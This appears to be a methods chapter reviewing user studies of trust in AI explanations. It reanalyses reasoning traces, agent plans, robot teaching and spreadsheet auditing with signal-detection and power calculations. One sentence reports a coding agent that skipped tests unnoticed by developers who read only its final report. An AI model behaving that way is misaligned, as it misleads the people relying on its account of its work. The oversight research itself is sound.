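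Benk and Miller's own experiment shows that measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in bias. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme, some with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Compared with people who had no AI, those who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there (c was 0.19 lower), and those who also received an explanation needed even less (0.34 lower). Neither sensitivity nor accuracy differed significantly. Here c measures how readily people reported a theme, not how readily they accepted the AI's advice, so it does not measure trust. Researchers who report a bias should specify which answer it favours.

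### Five ways to present an LLM's answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared the explanations that LLM users see, using acceptance rates and false trust. They recruited 125 high school graduates online and showed each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an argument about such problems but mostly not enough to solve them.

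The LLM DeepSeek R1 supplied the answers. Four of each person's eight answers were right and four were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the software drew the others at random from a larger set. Chance assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the full reasoning trace that R1 had produced
- the answer with a summary of that trace by another model
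- the answer with an argument of up to 250 words that it was correct, which a third model wrote afterwards
- the answer with arguments for and against it, of up to 250 words each.

For each problem, participants first said whether they knew the answer, might be able to work it out, or could not solve it. Those who claimed to know the answer gave their own. Everyone then saw the AI's answer, judged whether it was correct, and rated their confidence and trust. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment, on top of a $3 base payment.

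The first set of results shows how many answers people believed and how many of those were wrong.

| Display | Answers judged correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% |

The second set separates right answers from wrong ones. The accuracy figures come from the paper's appendix and are consistent with the acceptance rates. The accuracy figures in the main text differ from these by up to 1.3 percentage points.

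| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right, and that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

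### Whether only two-sided explanations help

The published figures do not support that conclusion. People who saw the trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost the same share of the wrong ones, which is the effect an informative explanation should have. Sensitivity and bias, calculated from the acceptance rates, lead to the same result.

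| Display | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 0.54 | −0.19 |

For the trace, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(54%) is 0.10, which gives a d′ of 0.57. The two-sided explanation has a d′ of 0.54, so the trace did at least as well. The two explanations differ in bias. People who saw the trace were more willing to accept answers, while people who saw both sides had about the same threshold as those who saw no explanation.

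The paper also says that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust compared with the answer alone. Its own table shows the reverse, with the highest false trust in the answer-only group. Palod and colleagues explain in a footnote that participants who saw only the answer knew too little to tell whether it was right. This is plausible, but it implies that the other groups could tell a little better, and so that every kind of explanation carried some information.

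All these differences are uncertain. Each group judged at most 200 answers, and even if every answer counted as independent evidence, the 95% interval around a difference in d′ would extend about 0.5 in each direction, more than the gap of about 0.4 between the answer-only group and either the trace or the two-sided group. The calculation also pools people with different thresholds, which tends to make d′ a little too low.

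A regression in the appendix accounts for differences between people and between problems. The odds of a right judgment were lower in the answer-only group than in the two-sided group (odds ratio 0.72, P = 0.032), but about the same in the trace group as in the two-sided group (odds ratio 1.01, P = 0.933). Dividing one ratio by the other suggests that the trace group had almost the same advantage over the answer-only group as the two-sided group did, though the paper does not report this comparison. The significant result is fragile, because a simpler comparison in the same appendix puts the two-sided group's lead over the answer-only group at 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0).

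The regression better supports a narrower claim. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only an argument for its answer had higher odds of accepting it than people who saw both sides (odds ratio 1.73, P = 0.017). The two-sided group accepted the fewest wrong answers of any group, which is valuable where accepting a wrong answer does serious damage. Compared with the group that saw the trace, it accepted about seven fewer of every 100 wrong answers, but also rejected about seven more of every 100 right ones.

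Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often the system fails. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had kept the same acceptance rates, they would have judged 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from a more reliable system. If the second argument mainly makes people more cautious than the trace does, a plain warning that half the answers are wrong might have the same effect with far less text, which a sixth group could have tested.

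### What participants knew and what they found helpful

Palod and colleagues also grouped the judgments by how familiar people were with each problem. The cases where people could not solve the problem come closest to what the researchers set out to examine.

| Display | Right judgments: "I cannot solve this" | Right judgments: might solve it with time | Right judgments: knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
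| Answer only | 46.7% | 47.4% | 80.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 58.9% | 61.7% | 63.6% |
| Summary of the trace | 57.0% | 51.8% | 79.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 51.2% | 61.0% | 76.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 56.7% | 64.0% | 61.5% |

The trace did best among people who could not solve the problem, and it also had the lowest false trust in that group (43.9%, compared with 45.9% for the two-sided explanation). The two-sided explanation did best among people who thought they might solve it. People who already knew the answer did best without any explanation. These subgroups are small and based on self-reports, so the order within each column could easily change if the study were repeated.

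People's helpfulness ratings poorly reflected how well the explanations helped them judge the AI's answers. They found the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0% of cases and the trace in only 56.5%, although the trace led to slightly more correct judgments. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. These percentages imply that the AI was wrong in about 56% of the cases with an unhelpful trace and 45% of those with a helpful one. A confusing trace may therefore have been a weak sign of a wrong answer. But people rated helpfulness after judging the answer, and some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

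### What carries over to plans

These participants judged answers to exam problems, which differ from plans in ways that affect the results. "Option A" gives no clue to how the LLM reached it, so any explanation adds a great deal. People can partly check a plan from its steps alone, so the comparison group in an experiment on plans starts with more information, and explanations may add less. An exam answer is also either right or wrong, but a plan can reach its goal using too many resources, or need only one step changed. The experimenter therefore has to set a standard, such as a limit on resources, before counting such a plan as good or bad.

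The design is easier to apply to an agent's plans than the percentages are. A balanced set of right and wrong proposals, a group that sees no explanation and a small payment for each right judgment would work just as well for plans. Agents also show users the same kinds of text, such as summaries of reasoning and arguments written after the fact. A two-sided explanation of a plan might be "The south corridor is the shortest open route, but the last water reading is an hour old."

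The case against a plan needs more care than Palod and colleagues took. They had an LLM argue against every answer, including the right ones. For one correctly solved integral, the argument against it listed mistakes someone might have made, such as getting a sign wrong. A warning that fits every proposal can make people less willing to accept proposals, but it cannot help them tell proposals apart. The arguments against should be based on facts that differ between good and bad plans. The two-sided explanations could also be twice as long as the one-sided ones, so another group should see a second supporting argument of the same length in place of the argument against.

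### Six ways to lay out the reasoning

If reasoning helps people judge an answer, its format may matter too. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, September 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning for problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research that it had solved correctly in every format. The researchers then added one error to some of the texts, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, and asked participants to find it.

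The table gives counts instead of percentages because the numbers are small. The column on errors includes everyone who saw a flawed text, while the paper's percentages exclude people who did not pick a step.

| Format | Chosen as most helpful overall | Sound texts flagged as flawed | Errors located | Would rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 2 of 26 | 21 of 24 | 4.04 |
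| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 5 of 26 | 12 of 24 | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 5 of 24 | 19 of 26 | 3.52 |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 4 of 23 | 12 of 27 | 3.54 |
| Direct answer | 6% | 3 of 24 | 15 of 26 | 3.32 |
| Several attempts with a majority vote | 0% | 13 of 104 | 30 of 46 | 3.37 |

The most popular format set out a plan before carrying it out. But people found the exact error in only half of its flawed texts, compared with seven in eight when the reasoning was a plain series of steps. Lim and colleagues also emphasise that people raised more false alarms with the plan format, but that difference comes from three texts and could easily be chance.

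People noticed that something was wrong in nearly all the flawed texts, 23 of 24 with the plan format and 22 of 24 with plain steps. Their sensitivity to errors (d′) was also nearly the same, at 2.6 for the plan format and 2.8 for plain steps. The formats differed in whether people could point to the faulty step, which matters because an agent's user has to tell the agent what to change. In the plan format, a mistake can affect both the plan and its execution, so people may have noticed its consequences and blamed the wrong step.

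The study's trust results are less informative. Lim and colleagues adapted their questions from existing scales, including those in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), and asked how much people would rely on the reasoning and whether they would verify it first. People gave these ratings on a separate problem, for which all six texts led to the right answer. High trust was deserved in every case, so the ratings cannot show which format makes people trust wrong answers. They also record expected rather than actual behavior.

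### When explanations change people's minds

Acceptance can overstate reliance, because a person who accepts a route may have preferred it anyway. A stricter measure is how often people give up their own choice for the AI's. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. In each of 15 cases, they made a decision, saw an AI's suggestion, and then decided again. The AI was right in 11 cases. Depending on the group, people saw either no explanation or the facts that had influenced the AI, shown through highlighting, a bar chart or text.

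When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its suggestion 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. That gives a d′ of 0.36, so they had some ability to tell when to give way, but not much. They made the right choice in 65.5% of cases before seeing the suggestion and 72.3% afterwards. The formula in *Beyond AI advice* makes it possible to check how these figures fit together. If h is the person's own accuracy, r the AI's, and a and b the rates of switching to right and wrong suggestions, then

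final accuracy = hr + h(1 − r)(1 − b) + (1 − h)r × a

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second those where the person rightly keeps their own answer, and the third those where the person rightly switches to the AI's. With the figures above, the formula gives 71.7%, close to the observed result. A person who always followed the AI would have been right 73.3% of the time. The participants resisted most of the AI's wrong suggestions, but they also resisted about half of the right ones, so they did no better than if they had always followed it.

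The form of the explanation seemed to matter a great deal. In Spillner and colleagues' model, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. The highlighting contained the same kind of information but had no significant effect. The 95% intervals are very wide, from 2.0 to 21.7 for the text and from 1.2 to 20.7 for the chart.

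More switching did not mean better judgment. Among people with no AI experience, those who read the text switched to 76.7% of the right suggestions and 73.3% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of only 0.11. The text persuaded them almost regardless of whether the AI was right. Readers with AI experience switched to 51.1% of the right suggestions and 36.9% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.36.

The comparison between formats has a serious weakness. The team tested the text and the bar chart in a second round, with a different AI from the one used for the highlighting and the group without explanations. The two AIs were right equally often, but they may have been wrong about different students, and one AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The analysis was also exploratory, because the team had planned to answer other questions and changed course after finding that many people barely read the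 explanations.

As an attention check, one explanation in the second round included an instruction to choose the option the AI had not suggested. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In all these cases, the AI had agreed with the person's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people took about half as long over their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. An experiment in which people already agree with most of the proposals may therefore be a poor test of its explanations, because few participants will have read them.

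### Testing whether trust follows performance

The studies so far tested whether people trust the right proposals from one system. Trust should also differ between a good system and a bad one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November by varying the quality of an LLM assistant. People answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant and could revise their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant always, half the time or never argued for the right answer. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much this record affected the assistant's influence.

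| Assistant's record | People persuaded when they learned the right answers | People persuaded when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People learned whom to believe when they received feedback, but without it, an assistant that had been wrong every time was no less persuasive than one that had been right every time. The conversations alone evidently did not give people enough information to judge the assistant, even though it had to defend its answers at length.

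Jones and colleagues varied the assistant's record, not the amount of explanation, but a study of plans could use the same method by testing each kind of explanation with a reliable and an unreliable planner. If an explanation improves calibration, the two planners should differ more in acceptance and trust ratings with the explanation than without it. The study could also withhold the plans' outcomes to test whether the explanation can replace feedback. This matters because people who approve an agent's plan may not find out for weeks whether it was a good one.

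### Measures to report together

Assessing trust and whether it is deserved requires a few measures, most of which come from the same record of what people accepted and rejected.

| What to report | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| The share of proposals that were wrong | Overall acceptance, right decisions and false trust all depend on it |
| Acceptance of right and of wrong proposals, as counts | Other researchers can calculate every other measure from these |
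| Sensitivity and bias, with intervals | They separate better judgment from greater willingness to accept |
| False trust | It is the risk that a user takes in acting on an accepted proposal |
| Trust and distrust scores | They record people's attitudes, which can change without any change in behaviour |

Sensitivity is the best single test of whether an explanation informs people, and bias measures its other effects on them. The false trust rate is most useful if the experimenter also recalculates it for the error rate users will meet in practice, which lowered it from 33% to 5% in the example.

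Trust ratings are much more informative when people give one after every proposal, because the experimenter can then subtract the average rating for wrong proposals from the average for right ones. If an explanation raises both averages by a point, people trust the system more, but their trust is no better calibrated. If it increases the difference, their trust is better calibrated, even if the overall average falls. Palod and colleagues collected trust ratings after each of their eight problems but do not analyse them in their paper.

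## Measuring task results, effort and satisfaction

People can accept the right plans and still finish late, exhausted or with a poor result. To find out whether an explanation improves the joint work, the experimenter also has to measure task results and the person's effort.

### Scoring the joint work

In the flooded building, the result could be the share of rooms the team searches in 40 minutes, or a score that weights rooms, time and battery by their importance to the mission. The experimenter should choose the weights before seeing any data, because a team that searches more rooms but drains the battery can rank first or last depending on the weights.

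A participant can make the right decision about a plan and still get a bad result. In the study of LLM agents by He and colleagues, the agent started from a flawless plan 717 times and still produced a wrong result in 235 cases (33%), mostly by filling in a wrong detail or failing to choose a valid action. If the experimenter scores only the result, participants who rightly approved those plans will seem careless. The decision and the result therefore need separate scores.

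The experimenter can plant known errors in some plans and count those that participants report or correct before execution. The experimenter should also separately count needless changes to good plans, since a person who rewrites everything will remove some errors by accident.

Researchers should time the whole task. Suppose an explanation adds 30 seconds of reading to each of 20 proposals, or 10 minutes in all, but prevents two dead ends that would each have taken 8 minutes. The team finishes 6 minutes sooner even though each decision takes longer.

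If the system learns from people, the quality of their feedback is also a result to measure. The experimenter can compare the goals the system has learned with the intended ones. Yuan and colleagues did this and found that explanations made people better at teaching the scouts. The experimenter can also have the system plan with what it has learned and score those plans against the intended goals.

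### Standard scales for workload and satisfaction

The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. It has six questions.

| Subscale | What the question asks | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking did the task take? | Very low to very high |
| Physical demand | How physically demanding was it? | Very low to very high |
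| Temporal demand | How rushed was the pace? | Very low to very high |
| Performance | How successful were you? | Perfect to failure |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work? | Very low to very high |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged were you? | Very low to very high |

A high number on the performance scale means people thought they did badly, so all six scales point the same way and researchers can average them. Studies differ in how they use the scales. He and colleagues reported each subscale separately, on a range from −7 to 7. Ghosh and colleagues, who studied AI writing plans, used five-point ratings and left out physical demand. Scores from different studies are therefore rarely comparable. Leaving out a subscale matters even within one study. A person who rates mental demand 60 out of 100, physical demand 0, temporal demand 40, performance 20, effort 50 and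 frustration 10 averages 30 with all six scales and 36 without physical demand. For work at a screen, including physical demand mostly reduces any difference between the groups' averages.

Many researchers measure satisfaction with the Explanation Satisfaction Scale from *Measures for explainable AI*. People rate how far they agree that an explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete and is useful for their goals, and they can agree with all of these statements even if the explanation is false.

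People in the proposal-only condition have no explanation to rate, so their ratings can be compared with those of the other groups only if everyone rates statements about the whole interaction, such as "I had the information I needed to judge this route."

### Robots that explained what they were unsure of

A robot can also explain what it has not yet learned, so that people can teach it better. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table. The robot had to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and from people. Its earlier demonstrations covered three of these four goals well and the other poorly.

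Every participant knew all four goals and taught the robot under three conditions, guiding its arm by hand three times for each of two tasks. In one condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first carried out the movement it currently rated best, which resembles showing a plan without reasons. In the explanation condition, it named the goal it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop. The robot never combined a movement with an explanation, so the study compares the two but doesn't test the effect of adding an explanation to a plan.

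The team scored the movements that the robot would choose after learning, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best available movements. Extra demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 with the explanation, but lowered it by 0.018 when the robot only asked and by 0.016 when it showed its movement (F(2,22) = 14.94, P < 0.001). The explanation therefore improved the score by about 4% of the possible range compared with the other two conditions.

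Most of the gain came from how the robot interpreted what it saw. It assumed that a person produces a movement with a probability proportional to

e^(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

where φ₁ describes how well the movement serves goal 1, θ₁ is the weight of that goal, and β₁ expresses how much attention the person paid to it. If β is 0 for the laptop, a movement that passes close to it reveals nothing about how much the laptop matters. After an explanation, the robot set β high for the goal it had named and low for the others, since it had asked people to concentrate on that goal. In the other conditions it gave all demonstrations the same interpretation.

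When Merker and colleagues switched this adjustment off, the score in the explanation condition fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they switched it on in every condition, the conditions no longer differed significantly. A robot might therefore gain much of the benefit by adjusting its interpretation without explaining anything, although the adjustment is easier to justify when the robot has told people what to pay attention to.

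The explanation did change what people tried to teach. Those who received it overwhelmingly reported emphasising the goal it named, whereas those who watched the robot move often misidentified the problem. But the explanation was ambiguous. After hearing that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people kept the arm as far away as possible, and others moved it closer to demonstrate a safe working distance. Saying which way the robot was likely to err might have prevented this.

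### Choosing between two movements

Guiding an arm is hard work, so Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had another 12 participants teach by choosing between pairs of simulated movements for the same coffee task. Participants watched each pair and clicked on the movement they preferred, ten times per task. In two of the four conditions, they also saw a message with the goal the robot was uncertain about and a request to focus on it.

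The team also varied the robot's starting information. In two conditions, it kept everything it had inferred from poor demonstrations. In the other two, it discarded what it had inferred about the neglected goal, so its questions focused on that goal. Each participant experienced all four combinations.

| | Neither | Corrected starting belief | Explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in learned goals over "neither" (d_z) | | 1.36 | 1.55 | 5.84 |
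| Workload (0 to 100) | 24.7 | 25.1 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

Explaining helped the robot learn the intended goals (F(1,11) = 71.92, P < 0.001), and it helped more when the robot also started from the corrected belief. The effect size, d_z, was 5.84. Because d_z depends on how much the gains varied between people, this means that nearly everyone's robot learned more by a similar amount, though not necessarily a large one.

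As in the demonstration study, the explanation also changed how the robot interpreted people's choices. After naming a goal, the robot treated each choice as evidence about that goal alone. The four conditions don't separate the effect of this change from the explanation's effect on participants' attention. The message also always named the right goal, but a robot that misjudged what it didn't know would direct people to the wrong one.

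Focusing on one goal can eventually limit the robot's performance. In simulations with one neglected goal, the explanation helped early on, but the robot's score later declined because the answers didn't cover how to balance that goal against the others. One participant said they "liked balancing" the goals themselves. A robot could start with narrow questions and broaden them as it learns.

Explanations lowered workload by about seven points when people compared two animations, but had no significant effect on it when they guided the arm. Comparing animations is easier when only one thing matters, but explanations don't reduce the physical effort of moving an arm. Participants also found the explained choices easier to make (P = 0.002) and said they understood their purpose better (P = 0.026). Each of these ratings combined a positive statement, such as "I understood what each query was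 trying to learn", with a negative one, to guard against people who agree with everything. The overall preference ranking favoured explanations, but not significantly (P = 0.231).

### Letting people correct an agent's plan

The study by He and colleagues gave its 248 participants different amounts of control over the agent's six errands, but did not vary the reasons they saw for its plans. One group let the agent plan and act by itself, one could edit its plans, one could check and correct each action, and one could do both. The table shows how often the agent completed three of the errands correctly.

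| Errand | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set and change an alarm (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six errands | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The plan for exchanging currency put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of the transactions. People who could edit the plan could have fixed this by splitting the step, which a tutorial had taught them to do, but about nine in ten still ended up with a wrong result. Some people also made the plan for the alarm worse, although it was good to begin with. On average, involving people made no significant difference to the results.

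The plans looked convincing, and people in the two groups that could not edit them trusted an average of 87% of the good plans and 87% of the flawed ones. By this measure, they could not tell good plans from flawed ones. One participant commented that the plans "look nice" and saw nothing to improve. The three flawed plans were also for the riskier errands, such as paying off a credit card, where people might have been expected to check more carefully.

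That comparison depends on what counts as a flawed plan. The trust question was about the outcome, but the researchers scored the answers against an expert's rating of the plan. The agent completed the credit card payment 78% of the time without help, despite its flawed plan. It nearly always failed at the trip to Japan, despite a perfect plan, because it picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Someone who trusted the credit card plan was therefore often right about the outcome but was scored as wrong. Experimenters who ask about outcomes should score the answers by whether the agent completed the task correctly.

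Editing plans also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and the team paid the most involved group for 10 minutes beyond the expected 30. People who took part in a stage became less confident about it. About half of all errands went wrong, so lower confidence was not necessarily bad.

### Whether watching the process exposes defects

On the task of planning a trip to Japan, letting people check each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, because some of them noticed the unsuitable itinerary and changed it. This suggests that step-by-step oversight can help, although more than three-quarters of the trips still went wrong.

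Spreadsheets are a good place to study this because the finished sheet doesn't show how the agent made it. Suppose an agent writes a formula that adds up rows 2 to 40 of a table with 45 rows. The total looks plausible in the finished sheet, but a person who sees the formula and its highlighted range as the agent writes it is more likely to notice the missing rows.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, an agent that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause it shows what it did and why, along with the formula and the cells involved. The user can ask questions, correct that step alone, and compare the result with the original version.

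In an earlier trial with eight people, a description of each step was not enough. Users wanted to know why the agent had chosen one option over another, and four could not see the logic behind the computed values. Five hesitated to correct anything because they could not predict what else would change, so people may be unwilling to fix a defect even when an explanation reveals it.

Sixteen people then used both PISTA and an ordinary agent of equal capability. Sabouri and colleagues report that, with PISTA, participants caught errors that a review of the finished sheet would have missed and felt they had co-authored the results. Because PISTA adds explanations, pauses, questions and editing together, the comparison cannot show which of these helped. The claim about missed errors also needs a direct test, in which other people search finished sheets for the same errors.

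AI-written code poses a similar problem. In the sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, one agent skipped tests, and a developer who read only the final report could not have known. But the sessions were not an experiment, so they don't show whether developers who follow the log find more defects.

To separate explanation from control, an experimenter could plant the same defects in four versions of an agent's work.

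| | Users can only flag defects | Users can also edit each step |
|---|---|---|
| Steps without reasons | Group A | Group B |
| Steps with reasons | Group C | Group D |

Comparing A with C shows whether reasons help people find defects, and comparing A with B shows what control adds. A fifth group that sees only the finished work would show whether watching the steps helps. In the editing groups, a correction can remove a later defect before anyone sees it, so the experimenter should score each person only on the defects they encountered. The experimenter should also record whether people repair the defects they flag, since users in the PISTA trial were reluctant to.

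### Making people answer questions about a plan

Required questions are another way to direct attention to a plan. They make it harder to approve a plan without reading it, though they give people no new facts. Ghosh and colleagues tested them with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. An LLM had written a plan and a draft for each task. Two plans were sound. The other three had a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps, and these flaws also made the drafts worse.

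In the assumptions group, people picked a step and chose from a short list what the AI must have assumed when planning it. In the what-if group, they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and the control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted error.

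Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and only the difference between these two groups was significant (P = 0.008). The raw results therefore support asking about assumptions instead of what-ifs, but they don't establish that asking about assumptions reduces overreliance compared with asking no questions.

A statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks seems to contradict even this. It puts accuracy at 33% in the assumptions group, 42% in the group with both kinds of question, 52% in the control group and 58% in the what-if group, exactly the reverse of the order in the raw data. It also gives higher accuracy on the faulty plans, although people did worse on those. The most likely explanation is that the model predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. If so, the assumptions group was right 67% of the time and the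 control group 48%. That would be a large benefit, but it is unclear whether it is reliable. One of the model's tests gives P = 0.002 for these two groups, while another, which allows for multiple comparisons, gives P = 0.33.

Dropouts are another reason to doubt the result. The software assigned people to the four groups in turn, but 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If impatient people were more likely to give up on the assumption questions, those who remained would have found more errors even without those questions.

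The questions may also have worked simply because they sent people back to the plan. In separate interviews, 5 of 12 participants focused on the draft at first, and both kinds of question led people to inspect steps and source material they had skipped. A study could test this by asking another group an easy question about the plan, such as which step is longest. If that group found just as many errors, the content of the assumption questions would matter less than the interruption.

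### When people prefer what helps them less

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that people found the what-if questions more helpful even though the assumption questions worked better. The what-if questions did get higher helpfulness ratings, but not significantly, and six interviewees preferred the assumption questions while four preferred the what-if questions. The mismatch between how helpful the questions seemed and how well they worked is clearer in the group that answered both kinds. This group gave significantly higher helpfulness ratings than either of the other groups but showed no significant reduction in overreliance. It also found the questions more mentally demanding than the assumptions group did.

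Answering more questions probably makes a review feel more thorough. People who never learn which errors they missed can only judge how the review felt, and a thorough review feels useful even when it finds nothing. A smooth review may also feel useful when it finds nothing. In the study by He and colleagues, more than 80% of the comments were positive about an assistant that got only 52% of the errands right.

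Effort can lower ratings, which may be why people disliked the most effective designs in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. But better results do not always require more effort. In the study of choices between robot movements, explanations improved learning and lowered workload.

An experimenter can find out how much of the gap comes from missing feedback by asking people to rate their satisfaction before and after showing them which errors they caught. If ratings move towards the display that worked better, people had misjudged its benefit. If ratings don't move, people may understand the benefit but still think it isn't worth the effort.

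People who dislike required questions may be right, because the questions can take more time than they save. Suppose they take two minutes per plan, or 200 minutes per 100 plans, and lead people to catch errors in 5 more of those plans. If each missed error takes an hour to repair, the questions save 300 minutes of repair time, but if it takes 20 minutes, they save only 100.

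## Analysing the results and reading a null finding

Several of the experiments described so far found no significant difference in trust between people who saw explanations and people who did not. This can mean that explanations have little effect on trust, or that the experiment had too few participants to detect an effect.

### How many people an experiment needs

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will give a significant result if a real effect of a certain size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% and call a result significant if P is below 0.05. They often express the size of the effect as Cohen's d, which is measured in standard deviations. With n people in each group, the smallest difference that an experiment can detect with 80% power is roughly

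d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. On the standard bell curve, 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and 0.84 is the extra distance that puts 80% of results beyond that threshold. The last column of the table is based on an assumed standard deviation of 1.2 points for trust ratings.

| People per group | Smallest detectable d | On a 7-point trust scale |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.8 | 1.0 points |
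| 45 | 0.6 | 0.7 points |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.6 points |
| 175 | 0.3 | 0.4 points |

The scout experiment had 45 people per group, and Palod and colleagues' comparison of LLM explanations had 25. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many people. For a within-subjects comparison, the smallest detectable change is 2.8/√n standard deviations of people's individual changes, so 45 people are enough to detect a change of about 0.42 standard deviations.

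Few researchers report such calculations. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, found them in only 5 of 68 experiments from two robotics conferences. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies, 81 of which had fewer than 100 participants in total. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 21 quantitative studies with 16 participants or fewer, and only six of them listed this as a limitation.

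Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With 25 people per group, a difference is significant only if it reaches about 0.57 standard deviations. If the true difference is 0.3, the experiment will usually miss it, and any significant result in the right direction will be at least 1.9 times as large as the true difference.

An experimenter can do the calculation before recruiting anyone. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) planned for 318 people in six conditions, recruited 320 and kept 316. But the calculation depends on a guess about how much people's scores will vary. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. Each of four groups saw heatmaps meant to mark the part of each curve that decided its classification. The heatmaps' overlap with the right part was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%,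 depending on the group. The team assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points, which would let groups of 50 detect an 8.6-point drop in accuracy. With fully correct heatmaps, the standard deviation was 23.7 points, because some people worked out the rule and others kept guessing. The smallest drop the team could reliably detect between the 100% and 85% groups was therefore about 10 points.

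### Testing for the absence of a meaningful difference

If full explanations had raised trust in the scouts by 0.4 standard deviations, an experiment with 45 people per group would have failed to detect the increase about half the time. The non-significant result is therefore compatible with no effect and with an effect that a designer would care about. Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) reports that 108 articles in one psychology journal used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

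No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. The experimenter chooses the smallest difference that would matter, Δ. One test then checks whether the data rule out a difference of −Δ or lower, and another checks whether they rule out +Δ or higher. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

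In an invented example, average trust differs by 0.1 points, the standard deviation is 1.2, and a difference of 0.5 points would matter.

| | 45 people per group | 100 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| P in the ordinary test | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.32 to 0.52 | −0.18 to 0.38 |
| Conclusion | Undecided | Any difference is too small to matter |

Neither experiment found a significant difference, but only the larger one is evidence that explanations have little or no effect on trust. According to Lakens's tables, an equivalence test with limits of ±0.5 standard deviations needs 70 people per group for 80% power, and limits of ±0.3 need 191. With 45 per group, the limits would have to be about ±0.62 for the same power. Yuan and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can calculate the interval for trust.

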